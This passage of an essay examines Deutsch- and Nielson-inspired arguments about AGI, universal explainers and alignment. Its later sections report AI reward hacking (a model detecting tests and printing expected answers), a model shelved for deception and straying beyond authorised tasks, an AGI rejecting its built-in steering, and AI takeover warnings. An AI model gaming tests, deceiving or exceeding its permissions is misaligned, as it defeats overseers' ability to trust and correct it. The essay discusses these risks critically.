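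Nielson's own argument for AGI limits how he can separate it from today's AI. If some program could do everything a brain does, then inspiration must also be a computation, so calling AI "mechanical" can't distinguish it from a person, and the difference has to lie in which program is running. In episode 77 he asked whether human knowledge is physically different from what animals and immune systems produce, or whether people merely carry out "a broader and deeper search for solutions". If people only search more broadly, today's AI could be an early stage of AGI. His statements of 2018 and 2021 fit a difference in kind much better.

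### Conversation and disobedience

Nielson needs a way to recognise an AGI if somebody builds one. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Nielson responded in episode 50 by presenting what he calls the Turing Test 2.0.

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. This rewards deception, because even a brilliant machine would fail if it admitted to having had no childhood. Nielson's version removes the deception and makes the test more formal, according to *Explore every episode of the podcast The Theory of Anything*, but the notes there don't include the procedure or a pass mark. Without deception, passing can't mean being mistaken for a human. Presumably the judge would know which participant is the machine,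 and the machine would have to convince the judge that it understands the subject under discussion.

The proposal depends on the idea that people can easily and accurately tell from a conversation whether they are talking to an intelligent being. Lemoine's case poses a problem for this idea, because either LaMDA had a mind of some kind or an engineer who had talked with it at length was wrong.

Deutsch has a deeper objection to judging by behaviour alone. He thinks a judge also needs an explanation of how the program came up with its answers, because the knowledge in them may be the programmer's. He has the same doubt about the walking robot. Nielson takes this criticism seriously, but thinks some of Deutsch's fans misunderstand it and dismiss the Turing test for reasons that don't make sense.

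Some CritRats use a different test. They say AI is the opposite of human intelligence because it is obedient and people are disobedient. Nielson examined this claim with Gish in episode 108. In episode 121, on beliefs, he criticised "the disobedience criteria" and used them to illustrate the value and dangers of mythic belief systems, which he thinks people need even though they can confuse us. The notes don't detail his argument.

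Disobedience has obvious problems as a test of personhood. A faulty printer would pass it, and a conscientious soldier who follows orders would fail. The obedience of language models is also partly a commercial choice. Companies train a model first to predict text and then to follow instructions, so its obedience is poor evidence about what neural networks can do. A more useful test would be whether a system can conclude that it is working on the wrong problem and find a better one, which is again a matter of open-endedness.

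### Patel's case for hardware and scaling

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the threshold on which Nielson's distinction between today's AI and AGI depends in "Contra David Deutsch on AI" (January 2022). He summarises the argument on his website's *Essays* page by saying that the universal explainer hypothesis "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". Nielson calls Patel's alternative the "Hardware+Scaling hypothesis". It treats intelligence as a matter of degree that depends on the brain or computer. If that is right, AI has no threshold to cross, and making today's systems larger may be enough to produce AGI.

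In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Deutsch, Patel supported his side with figures. Between 21% and 24% of Americans in a national literacy survey couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. The IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which he said is as high as the correlation for one person taking the test on different days. Patel also described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, without having seen anyone open the door that way. This looked to him like a conjecture and a test, and so a limited form of creativity.

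Deutsch replied that hardware limits a mind only through speed and memory, and that people can extend both with technology. Brain damage can stop someone from reading a licence, but a quarter of the population can't be brain-damaged, so the rest must lack the relevant ideas or the wish to acquire them. The twins might be alike because of something no researcher has controlled for, such as how adults respond to some trait in children of a certain age. The cat is running a sophisticated inherited program that copes with new surroundings, but he said it can't tell a story, which takes the same kind of creativity as forming an explanation.

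Deutsch's example of a creative act was people around a campfire telling a scary story about a wolf. Any current chatbot can produce such a story. Deutsch could answer that the chatbot's story comes from human stories in its training data, but then storytelling no longer distinguishes AGI from today's AI, and we have to ask again where the knowledge came from.

Nielson spent episodes 53 to 55 on the dispute. He treated Patel's article as mainly a defence of IQ theory and questioned whether it represented Deutsch accurately. Episode 54 was mainly about criticisms of the hardware and scaling hypothesis. The notes don't list these criticisms, but Patel is credited in them with admitting that his hypothesis has problems. Nielson also asked whether an experiment showing that some people learn faster than others would refute universality, or only Brett Hall's claim that everyone has an equal capacity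 to learn.

It would refute only Hall. Universality permits large differences in speed, so Patel's figures don't contradict it, but they do make it a weaker guide to AI. If one universal explainer can invent quantum computing while another can't read a licence, then knowing that a machine isn't a universal explainer tells us little about what it will achieve. Nielson also allows for intermediate cases, which make the threshold look more like Patel's continuum. He asked in episode 73 whether humans are only "approximately" universal explainers, and he accepts that some people reason without being universal.

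### The evidence from 2026

One reader of Deutsch argues in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* that language models "remix" their training data and never originate explanatory theories. This claim is stronger than any Nielson makes in his show notes, and easier to test.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month. The conjecture had been a famous open problem about the limits of efficient computation. For the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, a known algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing it would also give fast solutions to thousands of problems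 that computer scientists believe have none. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

This is strong evidence against the claim that models only remix. Deutsch's doubt about the robot doesn't apply here either, because no programmer already had the proof. Deutsch could still say that people supplied the mathematics it builds on, but every human mathematician also builds on other people's work. The proof is weaker evidence of open-endedness, because people had posed the problem two decades earlier and a proof has an unusually clear standard of success. It shows that a machine can have a new idea when given a problem, but doesn't show that a machine can find a worthwhile problem itself.

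Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group's own work, where success is harder to define. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

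The last part should especially interest a critical rationalist, because Popper's method needs criticism as much as conjecture, and a researcher who sticks with a first attempt and can't recognise a better one is failing at criticism. But plenty of people would also fall short of Epoch's standard, and Nielson wouldn't conclude that they aren't universal explainers. By his definition, neither poor performance nor good performance on a fixed set of tasks can show whether a system is universal.

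In episode 87, Nielson discussed whether anything could count against the universal explainer hypothesis. To refute it for humans, someone would need an explanation that no person could ever understand. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that if there is something humans can't think of, we can't think of it to check. An AI might one day supply an example by producing a theory that predicts well but that nobody can understand. Defenders could still say that people need more time or memory, since the hypothesis sets no limit on either.

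Sweetly Rational's *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense* accuses Hall of retreating to an unfalsifiable position. The critic prefers a boundary that can be measured, based on whether a system regenerates the conditions for its own existence, as a cell does and a clock doesn't. But a bacterium meets that criterion as a physicist does, so the critic also has to require "sufficient complexity", which is no easier to measure than creativity.

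Popper's ratchet, Nielson's rule that a repair must make a theory more testable, suggests another approach. A defender of universality could predict that specialists will need no more than, say, five years to understand any proof an AI finds, instead of allowing them unlimited time. The Unique Games proof is an early case, and Moshkovitz could already say what was new about it. Nielson could likewise name something that today's kind of AI will never do, such as finding a problem nobody gave it, solving it and persuading experts that it mattered. If a model then did so, that would count strongly against his separation of AI from AGI.

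## AI doom and the alignment of AGIs that would be people

Nielson's main argument about alignment grew out of a conversation about narcissism. In June 2022 Tracy, who was leading a discussion of personality disorders on the podcast, asked why we can't help people with such disorders today if everyone is a universal explainer, and whether the answer mattered for AGI safety. According to *Explore every episode of the podcast The Theory of Anything*, Nielson spent the next two episodes listing ways genes could influence people without making them less universal. In episode 49 he applied the idea to machines.

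### How genes steer people

By the end of episode 48 his list had seven entries. Genes shape the body, and a culture's standards of beauty then affect how a person's life goes. Genes also influence how the parts of the cortex grow, and so a person's abilities and interests. They influence perception, attention, and the brain's wiring for pleasure and pain. In all these ways they affect culture, which can then produce most of the effect. Finally, older parts of the brain that we share with other animals may sometimes take over.

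Nielson separates feelings from ideas and thinks feelings evolved much earlier. Hunger, for example, makes some ideas more attractive, but a hunger striker can still reject them. He describes genes as coercing us through pain and encouraging us through pleasure. This is a metaphor, since genes have no plans. Genes that made injuries hurt became common because the animals carrying them were more likely to survive.

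The argument of episode 49, from August 2022, goes like this:

1. Human beings are general intelligences.
2. Genes still steer them towards behaviour that spreads those genes, using pleasure and pain, attention and perception.
3. So it is possible to steer a general intelligence.
4. So people may be able to build a similar "alignment and safety" program into an AGI.

The notes to *AGI Alignment and Safety* start from Elon Musk's warning that AI research is like "summoning the demon" and may need regulation. Nielson replied by asking what would stop us from doing what our genes have already done. He then asked, "But even if we can, should we?"

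The first three steps are a good answer to anyone who thinks that a mind able to question every idea can't be given any inclinations. The fourth is weaker because it relies on a single example, which natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and because nobody knows how to write the program that such feelings would steer. But machine learning has a crude counterpart to pleasure. In reinforcement learning, which Nielson had covered in episode 43 that April, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded.

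### How well the steering works

Sex is pleasurable because, for most of our history, it led to children. People have since learned to have sex without having children, and average births per woman worldwide have fallen from about five in the 1960s to a little over two.

People who fear AI cite the same fact. Robert Wright and Liron Shapira discuss it in NonZero Newsletter's *Rationalism and AI Doomerism* as the "key Darwinian metaphor" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who has done most to spread the idea of AI doom. Natural selection favoured people only for leaving descendants, but it produced people who care about sex, food, friendship and music. Those desires went along with leaving descendants until people became clever enough to separate the two. Similarly, an AI trained to behave well might end up wanting something that merely went along with good behaviour during training. Its makers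 might discover this only once it was powerful enough to get what it wanted without behaving well.

So the example supports both Nielson's claim that steering is possible and Yudkowsky's claim that it's unreliable. Which claim matters more depends on how many failures we can tolerate. Most people eat, avoid injury and look after their children, and one person choosing not to have children makes no difference to a species of eight billion, but a single AGI that rejected its steering could matter a great deal if it were powerful enough.

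It also matters whose point of view we take. Scientific American's *Podcast Recap (November 2018)* (2018) covers how people can be evolutionary "losers" and still be human success stories. A childless composer doesn't see herself as a malfunction, and an AGI that had outgrown its makers' wishes might not see itself as one either.

Engineers would have some advantages over natural selection. They could test many copies of an AGI before releasing one, and change the design in days instead of generations. But their target would be less definite than natural selection's, which is leaving descendants and can be counted. *Position Paper* (2025) argues that human values are too vague, and differ too much between cultures, to form a single set that an AGI could be aligned with. It proposes that an AGI should have a personal code of ethics instead, and accepts that some people would object to any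 such code.

The hardest case for Nielson's account is psychopathy in children. A summary of Modern Wisdom's *The Genetics of Evil* (2026), an interview with the psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden, gives a heritability of up to 80% for antisocial behaviour in children who are also callous and unemotional. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that goes with genetic differences. A high figure doesn't mean the trait is fixed. Deutsch told Patel that a person's mental "software" can be genetic too, "but that doesn't mean it's immutable".

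Psychopathy is both encouraging and worrying for alignment. If genes can do so much to remove concern for others, engineers might find a way to build that concern into an AGI. But psychopaths can reason, plan and explain themselves perfectly well, which counts against the idea that any mind intelligent enough to understand morality will also care about it.

### If an AGI would be a person

Deutsch's answer to "should we?" is no. He told Patel that an AGI would be capable of everything we are, including science, art, falling in love, "and being good and evil". It would therefore be a person, and in "Creative Blocks" he concludes that treating it like any other program would be brainwashing, slavery and tyranny. He also calls this treatment cruelty to children, since an AGI would have to learn much as a child does. In *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, he makes the comparison more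 cheerfully, saying that "Wayward teenagers are also AIs."

He objects to controlling AGIs for practical as well as moral reasons. Creative beings won't stay enslaved forever, so trying to control them could provoke the rebellion it was meant to prevent. Popper's view of knowledge suggests another reason. Our moral ideas surely contain mistakes, and an AGI that couldn't question them would preserve those mistakes. If respectable slave owners had built an AGI in 1750 and permanently aligned it with their values, it would still be defending slavery.

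Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arrive at a similar policy, though they are far more worried about AGI. They expect AGIs to have goals that humans don't want, and think the resulting competition could lead to catastrophic violence. They think existing law would make this worse. They propose giving AGIs basic economic rights, such as owning property and making contracts, so that both sides have more to gain from trade than from war. That could work between parties of roughly equal strength, but it is less reassuring if one side becomes so strong that it no longer needs to trade.

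Peter Mawhorter, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, argues that an economy run on the labour of sentient AGIs would be a slave economy. He considers the objection that we could avoid the problem by making AGIs that want to serve us. The gene analogy makes this objection harder to dismiss, because every child is born with inclinations it didn't choose, and nobody calls that tyranny. An AGI that started life enjoying human company would be no worse off than we are.

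Deutsch could reply that a designer is responsible for a choice in a way that nature isn't. He told Patel that putting a human mind into an ape's brain might be possible but would be "highly immoral" because it would deliberately create a person in deficient hardware. Building an AGI to feel pain whenever it had a disobedient thought would be even more clearly immoral.

But it's hard to see how Nielson's proposal could provide both full control and full freedom. If an AGI can examine its built-in inclinations and reject them, it is as free as a human being, but those inclinations only partly protect its makers, just as our genes only partly control us. If it can't reject them, its makers may be safer, but Deutsch's charge of tyranny applies.

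Nielson accepts the premise that an AGI would be a universal explainer, but the notes to episode 49 end with the question of whether we should align one and don't show whether he accepts Deutsch's conclusion. He returned to coercion in episode 135, though in connection with libertarian politics. Nielson and Johansen write that he considered replacing the rule against starting violence with a principle of "least coercion", and asked whether "coercion" just means "whatever I dislike". Such a principle might allow mild inclinations in an AGI and rule out punishing its thoughts, but the notes don't apply it to AGIs.

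Deutsch also thinks AGIs would be no more dangerous than people, according to *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*. The obvious difficulty is speed. An AGI that thought a thousand times faster than a human would do a year's thinking in about nine hours, and its owner could run many copies. Deutsch answers that technology can speed up people too. That may be right in principle, but connecting a brain to faster hardware is a separate engineering problem, and people might not solve it before someone builds such an AGI.

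### The rational doomers

Episode 139, "The Rational Doomers", appeared in the spring of 2026. Nielson and Johansen had started recording something else, but got onto the subject of AI doomers and decided it was a fun topic. In the notes they ask what assumptions lie behind the belief in an imminent apocalypse, and why it has become so popular, especially among people "who consider themselves the most rational". They call the belief pessimistic, but don't identify the assumptions or explain the popularity there.

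Nielson's positions elsewhere give him reasons to dispute several common assumptions in arguments for doom. One is that larger versions of today's AI will become AGI. Another is that a superintelligence would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond an ant's, which can't be true if humans are universal explainers. He also isn't a Bayesian, so he has reason to distrust a precise probability of extinction calculated without comparable cases. Each of these objections would weaken some arguments for doom, but none shows that advanced AI is safe, because an AI that we could understand in principle could still defeat us before we understood it.

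Why the belief is popular is a separate question. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite*, Shapira recalls that the teaching he received about being rational came with a "payload", which was that AI is going to kill everybody and that this is why rationality matters so much. Another participant, Eneasz, said his own story was very much the same. If people learn about cognitive biases and AI doom from the same writers, it isn't surprising that many of them believe in both.

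This explanation of why rationalists believe in doom could be true even if they are right. One could explain the optimism of Deutsch's readers just as easily, since many of them found Popper through a book that also argues that problems are soluble. Popper thought that where an idea comes from has no bearing on whether it's true. He also complained that Marxists dismissed their critics as biased by class interest, and that psychoanalysts dismissed theirs as repressed. Anyone who answers doomers by diagnosing their pessimism is making the same mistake.

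### Optimism and timing

Deutsch's alternative to pessimism is the principle of optimism, that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge. He reasons that anything the laws of physics don't forbid can be achieved by someone who knows how. Nielson discussed the principle in episode 59, in June 2023, with Johansen and six guests, including Vaden Masrani. Their questions included whether all problems are soluble or only the "interesting" ones, and what "interesting" means. Nielson later asked Deutsch, in The Theory of Anything's *Interview with David Deutsch*, whether the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will remain, contradicts the principle.

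The problem with applying the principle to AI is that a solution may come too late. The Black Death killed at least a third of the people in Europe in the 14th century. Those deaths were due to a lack of knowledge in Deutsch's sense, because antibiotics can cure plague, but they weren't developed until about 600 years later. The principle implies that a solution exists, but not that anyone will find it before the problem kills them, and after extinction nobody would be left to look for it.

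In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch rejects "blind optimism", which means acting as though bad outcomes won't happen. He also rejects the precautionary principle, which means avoiding everything not known to be safe, because a society that stops creating knowledge can't deal with the dangers it already faces. This is a good argument against stopping progress in general, but it's less clear that it applies to delaying one technology while people learn how to control it, since they would still be creating knowledge.

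The principle is even compatible with predicting doom. When the host of Clearer Thinking asked Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said it would if we build it with anything like modern methods and our current "lack of understanding". Soares is predicting an evil that would be due to a lack of knowledge. He and Deutsch disagree about whether people will learn enough in time.

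The guests in episode 59 also discussed whether the "good guys" always win. Deutsch has said that good has one advantage over evil, which is that "the bad guys are wrong". But people who are wrong about morality can still get chemistry right. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo believed in a coming apocalypse, and they still made the nerve gas they released on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### Danger without a person

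Even if all these arguments about AGIs are correct, AI could still be disastrous, because something doesn't have to be a person to be dangerous. A virus can't explain anything, but it can kill millions. Yudkowsky writes in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* that the danger comes from powerful systems that search hard for ways to produce some outcome, whether or not they are conscious. He partly agrees with Deutsch about the ethics, and warns that we may accidentally create conscious minds that ought to have rights. Connor Leahy, another prominent critic of AI development, said on Clearer Thinking that he expects AI systems to be smarter than us and pursue some goal of their own, which by default wouldn't end well even though he doesn't expect them to hate us.

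The reply to Nielson is therefore that today's AI isn't safe just because it differs from AGI. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by fixing the code, or by writing something that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, much as people using contraception get the pleasure of sex without reproducing. Both approaches get full marks, so the training strengthens whichever one the model happens to try.

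There is evidence that alignment problems occur in practice. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A model doesn't need to be a universal explainer to misbehave in these ways. The case doesn't show that this model could have taken over anything, and OpenAI found the problems before release. But finding them in time depends on tests that a deceptive model can't fool.

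One possible critical rationalist answer is Deutsch's claim, on nav.al's *Deutsch Files III*, that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI. This is fair against anyone who claims that doom is certain, but it also rules out proofs of safety, and Christiano's warning is about systems that companies already know how to train. Another is Popper's argument that we can't predict the growth of knowledge, but that also means we can't predict that AI researchers will discover how to control what they build.

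A better answer is that a system without open-ended creativity should eventually run out of tricks, while people can keep inventing new defences. This gives Nielson's distinction some practical value, because it suggests dangerous AI would be more like a disease than a rival civilisation. But this again depends on people having time to respond, and a system can do a lot of damage with a limited set of tricks. AI has already produced a new construction in mathematics, so the set may not be very limited.

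By the standard of Popper's ratchet, both sides would need to make more testable claims. Christiano's warning at least covers a specific period, three years, although he wouldn't strictly be refuted if the "high risk" didn't come true. The mechanism is easier to test. Researchers can give models tasks with a flaw in the scoring and measure how often the models exploit it as training increases. If the rate kept rising despite attempts to fix it, that would count against treating misalignment as an ordinary engineering problem, whereas a rate that fell and stayed low on new kinds of tasks would count against Christiano.

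In the meantime, people have to decide what to build. Nielson raised a similar problem in episode 100, using masks during the COVID pandemic as his example. He asked Deutsch how to make a decision when you don't have enough data to test your theories severely. The notes don't include Deutsch's answer, but Popper's political philosophy offers one that suits AI. Popper thought the main purpose of democracy was to let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, because any method of choosing rulers will sometimes go wrong. By that standard, we should avoid AI systems that we couldn't switch off or replace after discovering a mistake.
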